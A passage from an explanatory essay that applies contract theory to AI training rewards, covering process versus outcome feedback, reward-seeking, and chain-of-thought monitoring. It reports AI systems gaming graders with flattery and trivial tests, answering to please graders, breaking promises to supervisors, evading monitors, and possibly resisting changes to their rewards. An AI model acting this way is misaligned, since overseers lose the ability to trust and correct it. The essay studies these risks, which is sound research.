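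Real investors may face this problem. Prat cites research from 1992 suggesting that American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds, even though pension investors monitor their managers more closely and discuss strategy with them. The pattern is consistent with the theory, but other differences between the two kinds of fund could also explain it.

Process feedback based on approval could create a similar pressure on AI systems. If an overseer scores a step partly by whether it looks like what a competent system would do, training will favor steps that match the overseer's expectations. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol would have scored badly under that rule. A developer can avoid Prat's exact problem by committing to a scoring formula in advance, but a formula that depends on a judge's impressions partly reintroduces the problem.

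Prat's argument favors outcome feedback when systems see things that their overseers don't. But the worst outcome in the model is one wrong decision, which lowers the principal's payoff by one unit. Judging only by consequences is much less attractive if one action could do irreversible damage, because the overseer would learn about it too late. Approving actions in advance, as in MONA, avoids that delay.

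### When the principal doesn't know the agent's options

The models so far assume that the principal knows roughly what the agent could do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, drops this assumption. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have others that the principal has never imagined. The principal has no probabilities for these and judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to.

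Suppose one known action produces output worth 1,500 on average and costs the agent 100. A contract that gives the agent a third of the output leaves them with 500 − 100 = 400 from this action. They will take an unknown action only if it leaves them at least as well off, so their average pay must be at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, so the principal is guaranteed at least 800 on average.

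A bonus for reaching a target protects the principal much less. Suppose the agent gets 500 whenever output reaches 750. The known action still leaves the agent with 400, but the agent might also have an action, unknown to the principal, that costs nothing and produces exactly 750. The agent would prefer that action because it leaves them with 500, and the principal would keep only 250.

Carroll proves that no single contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. That contract gives the agent a share equal to the square root of (cost ÷ average output) for the known action, which is about 26% in this example and raises the guarantee to 825. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can raise the guarantee further by choosing at random between linear contracts, provided the agent's unknown options don't depend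 on which contract is drawn.

The proof assumes that neither party minds risk, that the agent's pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, and that the unknown actions could be almost anything. Carroll extends the result to cases where the principal sees other measures besides output. If these help show how much effort a result must have taken the agent, the best contract is a weighted sum of all the measures. This gives some support to adding step scores and outcome scores with fixed weights, although the theorem doesn't require the weights to be positive.

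Carroll's result seems well suited to advanced AI, since developers can't list everything a very capable system might do. It implies that developers should give the system a constant share of the true outcome, with no thresholds to exploit. But the model assumes that output can't fall below a known minimum, which is zero in the example. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a lot from harmful actions, such as stealing all the output.

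Suppose the agent gets a third of any gain but doesn't share in losses, and discovers a free gamble with a 10% chance of gaining 15,000 and a 90% chance of losing 10,000. The agent's expected pay is 500 from the gamble and 400 from the known action, so the agent takes the gamble. The principal's expected loss is 8,000.

A principal who knows the largest possible loss, *L*, can adjust the contract by giving the agent a share of the amount by which the result exceeds −*L*. The agent then shares in losses as well as gains, but their pay never becomes negative. They also earn something for producing nothing at all, which becomes expensive when *L* is large. With the best share, Carroll's formula gives a guarantee of

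(√(1,500 + *L*) − √100)² − *L*

The principal's best guarantee is 825 when no loss is possible, 600 when the largest possible loss is 1,000, and zero when it is 4,900. If the agent could lose 10,000, the best guarantee is a loss of 545, so a principal who cared only about the worst case would do better not to hire the agent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute raises this problem in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Carroll's result assumes that the agent can't take actions, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal, and the institute doesn't want to rule out such actions for AI. One open problem it lists is how to find the best mechanism when reducing the chance of severe harm also makes the system less useful.

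## What changes because the designer sets the reward

An employer has to pay for every bonus, and an employee can turn down the job. Neither is true when a developer trains a language model, so a result from contract theory applies to training only if it doesn't depend on either condition.

| In an employment contract | In training |
|---|---|
| The principal pays the agent out of the gains | The reward is a number that costs nothing to hand out |
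| The agent can refuse the job | The system can't decline |
| Pay can't fall below some floor | A reward can be any number, including a negative one |
| The agent dislikes effort | The system has no given dislike of effort |
| The agent dislikes risk | Training aims for the highest average reward |
| The agent's preferences stay as they were | Each update alters the system's dispositions |

Working out the right score can be expensive, but a high score costs no more to give than a low one.

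### Free rewards

Very little of the wage bargain remains under GRPO, because neither a bigger bonus nor a fixed salary has any effect. The three solutions to the pens problem have outcome scores of 1, 1 and 0. They get exactly the same advantages if the developer raises the bonus by changing the scores to 1,000, 1,000 and 0, or adds a fixed salary by changing them to 51, 51 and 50.

In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) still describe training as a contract, which a model implicitly rejects when it doesn't converge on the desired output. This stretches the idea of refusal. An employee who refuses a job has a better option, and a higher salary might change their mind. Adding a fixed amount to every reward, like a salary, wouldn't help a model that isn't converging, because it hasn't learned the task.

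A designer who doesn't have to pay for rewards has one less reason to reward intermediate steps. In Zhang and Fang's example, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. The teacher did best by paying for a successful mid-term presentation, which left 2.75 on average after payments. If payments cost the teacher nothing, a bonus of 3 for a working program is enough to get the student to prepare, and to put in extra effort if the presentation still goes badly. The program then works 98% of the time, which is worth 4.90 to the teacher on average. Step scores may still help a system that doesn't yet know how to earn the final reward.

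The worst-case guarantee in Carroll's model also improves. The known action produced 1,500 on average and cost the agent 100, and the best linear contract guaranteed the principal 825. If the principal can set the reward equal to the whole output and still keep the output, the agent gets 1,400 from the known action after its cost. It will then switch only to an action that produces at least 1,400, so the principal is guaranteed that amount. If the reward is ten times the output, the guarantee rises to 1,490.

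Removing the floor on the agent's reward also makes reckless gambles less attractive. An agent that received a third of any gain but shared no losses would accept a 10% chance of gaining 15,000 and a 90% chance of losing 10,000. If the agent also bore a third of any loss, its expected reward from the gamble would be −2,500, and it would decline.

The system doesn't dislike effort by default, which has a drawback because developers pay for the computing power it uses. Many therefore penalize long answers. In the contract model, this amounts to deliberately giving the agent a dislike of effort.

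### A free reward for the wrong thing

The improved guarantees all assume that output, including any losses, is measured accurately. If it isn't, the designer gains nothing from being able to give rewards without paying for them.

In the contract models, distortion arises because the agent divides limited effort between activities. An AI system doesn't tire, but it still has to make choices like this. Suppose it writes a report with room for ten sentences, each of which either gives a finding or flatters the client. Each finding raises the client's rating by 1 and each flattering sentence raises it by 2, but only the findings are worth anything. If the reward is the rating, ten sentences of flattery get the highest reward. Multiplying the rating by 0.01 or 1,000 doesn't change this. If the developer instead subtracts 2 from the original rating for each flattering sentence, a finding adds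 1 to the reward and flattery adds 0, so ten findings get the highest reward.

Using one measure to correct another therefore works as well in training as in employment. Weakening the bonus, Holmström and Milgrom's main remedy, is harder to apply in training. GRPO cancels out the overall scale of the reward, so a developer who wants the same effect has to change the rewards' relative weights or penalize the system more heavily for moving away from its starting behavior.

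Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to balancing rewards. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers in. They argue that if the reward for cooperative driving is unreliable, the designer may need to make the reward for speed weaker than it could be.

They also point out that an employment contract includes many terms that nobody wrote down. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract pays only for boxes, because they might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose their reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A language model is somewhere in between, since its training text includes a lot about how people treat other people's property. But if breakages don't affect the reward, further training does nothing to preserve the careful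 habits it learned from that text, and may weaken them if they slow down the moving of boxes.

### Paying for noise in samples

In the employment models, agents disliked risk, so principals had to pay them more when performance measures were noisy. AI systems are trained to maximize average reward, so the designer doesn't have to compensate them for risk. This removes the trade-off between risk and incentives, which was the reason to keep the total weight on noisy measures low.

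Noise still has a cost, though, because the developer needs more samples to find out which behavior is better. If the errors in *n* scores are independent,

variance of the average = variance of one score ÷ *n*

In the earlier example, outcome scores have a variance of 4 and step scores have a variance of 1. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average quality of some behavior with a standard error of at most 0.1, so the estimate's variance can be at most 0.01.

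| Process weight (λ) | Variance of one combined score | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 4 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 1 (process only) | 1 | 100 |

The best λ is again 0.8, because weighting by precision minimizes the variance regardless of why variance is undesirable. But getting λ wrong does less harm here. An employer who used equal weights would impose extra risk on the worker in every pay period, whereas a developer could make up for the same mistake with 45 more samples.

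The calculation changes if step scores take much more computing power than outcome scores. Suppose scoring a solution's outcome takes 1 unit and scoring its steps takes 10. Scoring 400 solutions by outcome alone then takes 400 units, while scoring 80 by both methods takes 880. The developer should therefore leave out the step scores, even though they are informative and less noisy than the outcome scores. This doesn't contradict the informativeness principle, which applies only to signals that take no resources to collect.

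More samples don't help with distortion. If a judge overrates padded solutions by 0.3 on average, the expected squared error in their average score is

0.3² + variance ÷ *n*

With a variance of 1, the error is 0.10 after 100 samples and 0.0901 after 10,000. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the judge's bias, and training on more samples only makes the system reproduce that bias more consistently.

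Some ways of reducing distortion also add noise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers could reward a photo-tagging system for its effect on the whole business, including advertising revenue and bad publicity. They compare this to selling the firm to the agent, which gives the agent the owner's incentives. But improving one tag has a tiny effect on revenue. If the effect is a thousandth of the standard deviation in revenue, the developer needs about a million samples just to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

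### Does the system want its reward?

A bonus works because the employee wants money and knows how to earn it, whereas each training update changes the system's behavior directly, so the system doesn't need to want anything.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained with policy-gradient methods probably won't come to care mainly about reward. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash there. The robot may eventually learn what the button does, but it would have no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can. Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness without making fitness their main goal.

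Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Most reward hacking doesn't meet this definition. When the system in the MONA experiment wrote the same easy test ten times, it may have been pursuing the reward, or it may have just learned to write tests that its programs would pass.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher if it chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded than if it tries to complete the task. Training should therefore favor choosing actions for their expected reward. Steven Byrnes thought Turner should say only that a system won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. A system might learn early in training to like completing tasks, then realize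 that certain experiences would change this and avoid them. Christiano answered that, in practice, this would require the reward to match task completion perfectly. Lukas Finnveden explained that such a match is unlikely with human feedback, because a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

Turner wrote that he had not yet analyzed training that starts with a language model. This has become the most important case, and it weakens the argument. The robot had to discover the button after it had learned to care about trash, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward.

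The best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The project tested whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

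If the first copy uses compact loops 70% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The researchers needed an opposing authority because a model told only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing.

The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. Honesty showed a similar pattern. Late in training, whether the model broke a promise to its supervisor depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on. In a separate example, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after noticing stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

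Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their definition leaves the model's final goal open. For contract theory, though, it may be enough that the model's beliefs about the reward influence what it does. The theory's assumption that an agent responds to expected pay seems to fit language models better late in reinforcement learning than early on. But the versions studied hadn't been through safety training, so the models people use may respond less to expected reward.

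### How far the analogy goes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize that an employee arrives with their own goals, whereas the designer chooses the AI's goal. They argue that the AI and the designer can still want different things, because the designer has to state the goal as a reward, and the stated reward may differ from what the designer wants. Once training begins, the system may do well on the stated reward in ways that leave the designer worse off. This can happen even with a system that isn't very advanced, as with the boat that circled for points.

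They are more tentative about systems that can resist changes to their rewards. A developer might have to "buy out" such a system, much as an employer offers a worker something for agreeing to change a contract. The terms of the first reward would then affect how much the developer had to offer to change it. AISI raises a related problem in its research agenda. Most economic models take the agent's utility function as given, but training can change an AI's utility function, and a system that knows it is in training may want to prevent this.

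Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, is more skeptical. Siegmann agrees that contracts and rewards are hard to specify for similar reasons, including incomplete monitoring, unforeseen situations and unobservable goals, but thinks the comparison hasn't so far helped anyone understand or solve the alignment problem. Siegmann gives two important differences. Developers can train an AI to change its preferences, and they can reward it only before its release. After that, they usually have to rely on the habits it has acquired, whereas an employer can keep paying for good work.

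Siegmann suggests that training is in some ways more like a re-education camp for prisoners. Inmates may pretend to have changed, or may really change but behave differently once released. Neither problem arises in the basic contract models, which assume that the agent's preferences are known and that the contract applies for as long as the work continues.

Economists also disagree about whether agency models can show how dangerous advanced AI would be. These models measure part of what principals lose by delegating as agency rents, the extra benefits agents can get because principals can't monitor them perfectly. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who expect AI to differ radically from the agents in this large literature should have to explain why.

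One answer is that most of the models assume what is in dispute. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that a court will enforce the contract, and they rarely include an agent who is much more capable than the principal. A model that rules out catastrophic surprises can't be used to estimate how likely they are. Hanson replies that human employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so economists already have good reason to model that unawareness. He also thinks a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as they do for supply and demand.

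Carroll's model partly supports each view. It includes actions the principal hasn't imagined, and it shows how the best contract should change as the largest possible loss grows. But it takes the size of that loss as given and offers no way to estimate it. Agency models are better at showing how a given mismatch between a reward and a goal would affect behavior than at predicting how large the mismatch will be.

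### When rewarding a signal changes it

Holmström's proof assumes that the relationship between effort and the signal is fixed. Without that assumption, his result doesn't establish that a developer should reward every signal it can practically collect that carries information about the quality of the work, even if giving rewards uses no resources and the system is not risk-averse. The assumption holds for a repairman who can't change the record of which part failed when a machine breaks down, so the record means the same thing whether or not his pay depends on it.

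A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can reveal that the model is planning to cheat when its final answer might not. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that training a model on the content of its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

Developers can therefore include a judgment of the model's reasoning in the reward, or leave it out and use it to check how training is going. To compare these options, suppose that 10% of training runs produce a model with a dangerous habit. Releasing such a model costs 100, while catching it first and retraining costs 5. The check catches 80% of these models if it is left out of the reward. Including it makes the habit less common, but the check then catches only 20% of the models that still have it.

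| Use of the check | Runs with the habit | Share caught | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the reward | 10% | 80% | 2.40 |
| In the reward, with some benefit | 5% | 20% | 4.05 |
| In the reward, with a large benefit | 2% | 20% | 1.62 |

With these invented figures, the developer should put the check in the reward only if this would reduce the share of bad runs to below about 3%. Halving the number of bad runs isn't enough to make up for weakening the check. If the check kept its full power, any reduction would be worthwhile, so the argument depends on how much power a particular judgment loses once the system trains on it.

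### The case for only reading the reasoning

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the simplest version of the argument in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He says developers should train only on the final output and never on the method they use to detect misbehavior, because training on that method will make it stop working when they most need it.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unusually valuable check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman give the example of a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught this if it had been running.

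Judgments of ordinary correctness can also serve as an independent check if they are kept out of the reward. Only a separate look at the solutions showed that Palandye and colleagues' most accurate system often reasoned badly, and the VeriGate team needed a second PRM to see whether their system was gaming the first. Both teams would have had more trouble noticing that something was wrong if they had put every available judgment into the reward.

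The reward-seeking results strengthen the argument. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a well-intentioned model and one that only pursues a good score can behave identically while being graded. Punishing the second model's bad behavior may teach it more about what the grader rewards without changing its goal. The developer then needs some evidence of a kind the model hasn't learned to produce for the grader.

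### The case for rewarding it

The drawback of leaving a judgment out of the reward is that training does not penalize mistakes somebody has already found. In a system that Uesato and colleagues trained on right answers, almost a fifth of the correct answers had faulty reasoning behind them. If people rely on the reasoning as well as the answer, the developer has good reason to train the system on judgments of its steps.

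Reasoning can also become less informative even when it is kept out of the reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports that a wrong reward applied only to outputs can make reasoning less revealing. Newer models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. If monitoring the reasoning is going to lose its value as a check anyway, a developer gives up less by using that check in training now.

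The check may still be useful despite the decline, and even a weaker check can be worth keeping if the alternatives are worse. OpenAI says its concerns about Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Keeping training and checking completely separate may also be impossible. A developer who finds bad reasoning will presumably respond, for example by discarding the model and training another. Repeating this until a model passes also favors models whose problems the check misses. This selection pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, though. Picking one model out of eight provides at most three bits of selection, whereas a training run may apply the same judgment to millions of solutions.

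A developer could score the working in the finished answer and leave the private reasoning unscored. The user sees that working, so its quality matters directly. However, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between private reasoning and output, so training pressure on one also affects the other. This is an untested guess about why Anthropic's models appear to differ from OpenAI's.

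The two sides are often talking about different judgments. One is whether the work is correct, such as whether £14 is the right price for four pens, which an answer key or another judge can check again later. The other is whether the model intended to deceive its user, which is much harder to check without reading its private reasoning. A developer loses less by rewarding the first kind of judgment than the second, but a judge reading that reasoning may not be able to score one without also influencing the other.

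### What developers say they do

Writing for OpenAI in 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Six months later, OpenAI called preserving its ability to monitor those chains of thought a core goal of its research program.

In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 report saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. It didn't always follow this practice. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research estimates that someone who knew to look for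 the larger problem could have found it in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function.

Redwood Research adds that Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on monitoring the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe, so it may have taken less care here than with more central safeguards. The errors still make the chain of thought weaker evidence about those models. They also show that a check can become part of the reward without anyone intending it.

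Most of a reasoning model's steps are in its chain of thought, so a developer who follows these policies gives those steps zero process weight, however precise the step scores are. Process feedback can still cover an agent's tool use, or the proposals an overseer approves under MONA. In those cases, the overseer can read the private reasoning before deciding whether to approve the action, but has to avoid scoring the action by how acceptable the reasoning sounds.

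These policies are voluntary, and following them may put a developer at a disadvantage. Davies and Bearman suggest that each company may therefore hesitate to keep reasoning readable without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. They propose five measures that developers could publish, including how legible the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. They examined disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that each measure had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Disclosure may not be enough on its own, since OpenAI publicly reported the decline in Astra's monitorability and still released the model.

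## What changes because the system must first learn how to earn the reward

The agents in contract models know every action they could take and how likely each one is to earn the reward, so they choose the best one as soon as they see the contract. In Zhang and Fang's example, a bonus for a working program was enough to make the student prepare, because the student already knew that preparing would help. A system in training doesn't know which actions will help, and it has to produce the rewarded behavior by chance before training can make that behavior more common. Process feedback can therefore teach the system work it can't yet do, a use that the contract models leave out.

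### One success in 1,024

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the system gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The system then solves the problem about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. It learns little from outcome feedback, because an attempt with nine right steps gets the same score of 0 as an attempt with none. If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves the problem in about 60% of attempts, and outcome feedback gives it many successes to learn from.

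The table compares two ways of finding a correct solution. The system can write whole solutions until one passes an answer check, or it can retry each step until that step passes a step check, then move to the next.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that the solution is right | Steps written per right solution, checking answers | Steps written per right solution, checking steps | Groups of eight attempts with both right and wrong answers |
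|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10,240 | 20 | 1% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 354 | 14.3 | 20% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 93 | 12.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 29 | 11.1 | 97% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 17 | 10.5 | 98% |

Checking each step cuts the work by a factor of 512 in the first row and by only 1.6 in the last. The gap is wider for longer problems. If a problem had twenty steps and the system had a 50% chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in a million full attempts. With each step checked, it would reach a correct solution after trying about 40 steps.

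These figures assume a perfect judge, but a mediocre one would still help a great deal. If the judge also passes one wrong step in ten, a step that passes in the first row is right 91% of the time, and the finished solution is right 39% of the time instead of 0.1%. (This is a search with a fixed system. A system that trained on the judge's scores might learn to produce the wrong steps that pass.)

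### Weak models and hard tasks

The arithmetic implies that process feedback should matter most for weak models and hard tasks. Step scores improved Palandye and colleagues' very small model and VeriGate's smaller model, which is consistent with this, but neither study isolates the effect of the starting success rate.

Outcome training does stall in practice when very few attempts earn a reward, as expected from the arithmetic. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, so in nearly every group, all the attempts received zero reward. After a series of fixes had made the training stable, the average reward was about 0.18, slightly below its level near the start, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. The training set had only about 280 problems, which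 probably made learning harder.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) ran a cleaner test by keeping the model the same and changing the difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a star-shaped network, from the center to the tip of one branch. They tried four training methods. One was plain outcome training, two added step scores, and the last rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. With three branches of three points each, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and all four methods taught it the task. With ten branches of ten points each, it never succeeded before training, and its success rate stayed at zero with all four methods.

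The step scores measured progress, meaning how much each step changed the chance of success. They failed because no step changes that chance when every continuation fails. The researchers then estimated progress with stronger models that solved the hard task 65% or 85% of the time. This gave nonzero scores to at least half the steps, but the system still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models' behavior was too different from the system's own.

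Step scores can help a system that never succeeds only if they don't depend on its successes. For example, a judge could read and score each step, or a program could check whether each step is legal. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test scores of this kind.

The model succeeded when training mixed in an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five points, and rewarded only right answers. The easier problems had to call for the same skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess, and when the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helped with the hard task. Liu, Dhole and colleagues also found that step scores failed on their deduction puzzles, while adding a correct solution to every group worked. In both studies, simpler ways of getting a weak system to its first success were more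 reliable than step scores.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes need not take far more data than learning from process feedback, provided the data meet a certain condition. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts, which sees either a reward for every step (process feedback) or only the total reward for each attempt (outcome feedback).

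Their method reconstructs the missing step rewards by looking for step scores whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. If two attempts differ only in their last step and have totals of 3 and 2, the last step of the first attempt must be worth 1 more. The learner fills in these estimates and carries on as if somebody had scored every step. For any new policy, the error in its estimated total reward is then at most about

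*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(number of possible reward functions) ÷ number of attempts)

where *H* is the number of steps and *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy's behavior. The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with *H*³. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, which is mild compared with the drop from one success in a thousand to one in a million.

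A matching total for a single attempt is weak evidence about its steps, since an error of +2 on one step could hide an error of −2 on another. The proof gets around this by using many attempts that pass through the same situation. Suppose they reach the same halfway point by different routes and leave it by different routes. If the first-half scores were too high on some routes and too low on others, no single set of second-half errors could cancel them all, so some totals would be wrong.

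The theorem defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, so it compares two views of the same reward. An answer key's scores need not match that sum. In the pens problem, Solution B has one right step and C has two, but B scores 1 and C scores 0 against the key. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where a developer approves steps for being sound, whatever answer they lead to.

Jia and colleagues also examine step scores computed from outcomes. They prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes some policy's expected result leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding it by the expected result itself can favor a worse policy. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a system rewarded for a strong prover's chance of success learned to restate the question.

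### Why coverage decides the matter

The theorem's guarantee depends on *C*, the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often the new policy reaches a step in a situation to how often the data contain it. If a good policy takes some step in 40% of attempts and the data contain it in 10%, *C* is at least 4. If the data never contain a step that good behavior requires, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

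The size of *C* depends on what counts as a situation. If the ten steps in the example are stations on an assembly line and each station starts afresh, the situation is just the station number. The data contain the right version of each step half the time and a perfect policy always takes it, so *C* is 2. If the situation also includes everything done so far, *C* is 1,024, because only one attempt in 1,024 in the data gets all ten steps right and a perfect policy always does.

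A language model is in the second position because its situation is all the text it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that produce text token by token, covering the steps essentially means covering whole solutions. Their theorem still holds, but the number that was supposed to stay small can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

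*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves an exact link to success rates, using a related measure of coverage. The lowest coverage figure any best-performing policy can have is the average, over all problems, of 1 ÷ (the base model's chance of a correct answer). If the base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 1,024 attempts, the average is (2 + 1,024) ÷ 2 = 513. Nearly all of that comes from the hard problem, so coverage can be very poor even when the average success rate is good.

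### Learners that explore for themselves

A learner that makes its own attempts can collect new data if its existing data is bad. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the near-equivalence to such learners, provided that the task has low coverability, meaning that the best possible dataset would give good coverage of all the policies the learner might adopt. The paper's learner considers every set of rewards that roughly fits its experience so far, and tries the policy that would do best under the most favorable one. This requires too much computation to be practical for training.

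The same problem arises with text. If each of ten steps has two options and every history counts as a separate situation, there are 1,024 combinations of a history and a choice at the tenth step. No dataset can give each combination a share larger than 1/1,024, so the coverability is 1,024 for a learner that might adopt any of these policies.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the near-equivalence can fail in problems with only two steps. In their examples, rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with *d*² when the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with *d* when it sees only the total, even if it knows in advance where every action leads. The outcome version is as hard as a known search problem in which almost every choice earns the same reward, so the learner gets no hint until it is very close to the right one. The researchers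 designed these problems to be difficult, so the result rules out a general guarantee of near-equivalence but doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a setting closer to language model training. Each problem in their simplified model has exactly one right response, which is *N* tokens long, with *k* options for each token. In the worst case, the number of reward checks grows with *k*ᴺ if the system can check only finished responses, and with *N* × *k* if it can check after every token. With two options and ten tokens, *k*ᴺ is 1,024 and *N* × *k* is 20.

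Outcome feedback does much better where the base model already has a reasonable chance, α, of producing the right response, and the computation needed then grows with 1/α. A developer who wants the system to fail on no more than 5% of problems has to deal with the hard ones too, so the relevant α is the base model's chance at about the fifth percentile. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only outcome checks can avoid this barrier, which they describe as computational rather than statistical. Jia and colleagues start with a dataset that already contains good attempts, whereas here the system needs computation to find one.

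The same pattern appeared when they estimated how often Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved the MATH-500 problems before and after post-training. Post-training raised the estimated success rate overall, but on the hardest problems it was zero both before and after. Their case for process feedback is weaker, because their model assumes a single correct text and a step checker that never makes a mistake. Real problems have many good solutions, and a real judge has to recognize them.

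### Planning a route

The learning algorithm also matters. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat planning as finding a route between two points in a network where only some moves are legal. They analyzed two algorithms and then tested them on a very small language model, mainly with a network of 100 points.

Policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, learned from outcomes alone. The researchers prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, each update is the same as imitating the system's own correct routes. This training has an advantage over imitating a fixed set of examples because the system finds new routes during training. But after the system had solved every training problem, it kept narrowing its choices until it produced only one route for each pair of points, and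 its accuracy on new pairs fell.

Q-learning, the other algorithm, estimates the value of each move from the best value available after it. With outcome rewards alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The estimates for all moves to a given point eventually converged to a single number, because the same moves could follow any of them. An illegal jump to a useful point therefore received the same value as a legal move there.

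Process rewards fixed this collapse. The system gained 1 for reaching the destination and lost 1 for each illegal move, and its estimates converged to values that accurately showed which moves were legal and led to the destination. It did significantly better on new pairs of points than a system trained with policy gradients, and it kept several routes available. Developers rarely use Q-learning on language models, so we can't predict from the collapse what would happen under GRPO. Still, the step check in this experiment doesn't depend on success, because a program can identify an illegal move whether or not the route reaches the destination.

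### The best reward for a limited learner

If step scores help only because the learner is limited, the best reward depends on the learner as well as on the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, developed this idea into what became known as the optimal reward problem. A reward usually has two jobs. It expresses what the designer wants, and it guides the learner. The optimal reward problem separates them:

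best reward = the *r* that maximizes the designer's score for what the learner does when *r* guides it

A contract designer solves a similar problem but assumes that the agent will respond perfectly. A reward designer has to work with an actual learner, which may have limited memory, planning ability or time. Singh and colleagues found many rewards that led to better results than using the designer's own goal as the reward, even on simple problems.

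Suppose a robot stands in a corridor and can plan only two moves ahead. A letter worth 1 point lies one move to its right, and a parcel worth 10 lies four moves to its left. The task ends when it picks up either. If its reward is only the value of what it picks up, it takes the letter, because the parcel is beyond its planning range. If the designer adds 2 points for every move to the left, moving left twice earns 4 points, which is more than the letter is worth, so the robot heads left and gets the parcel. Rewarding moves to the left produces a better result, even though the designer doesn't care about those moves themselves.

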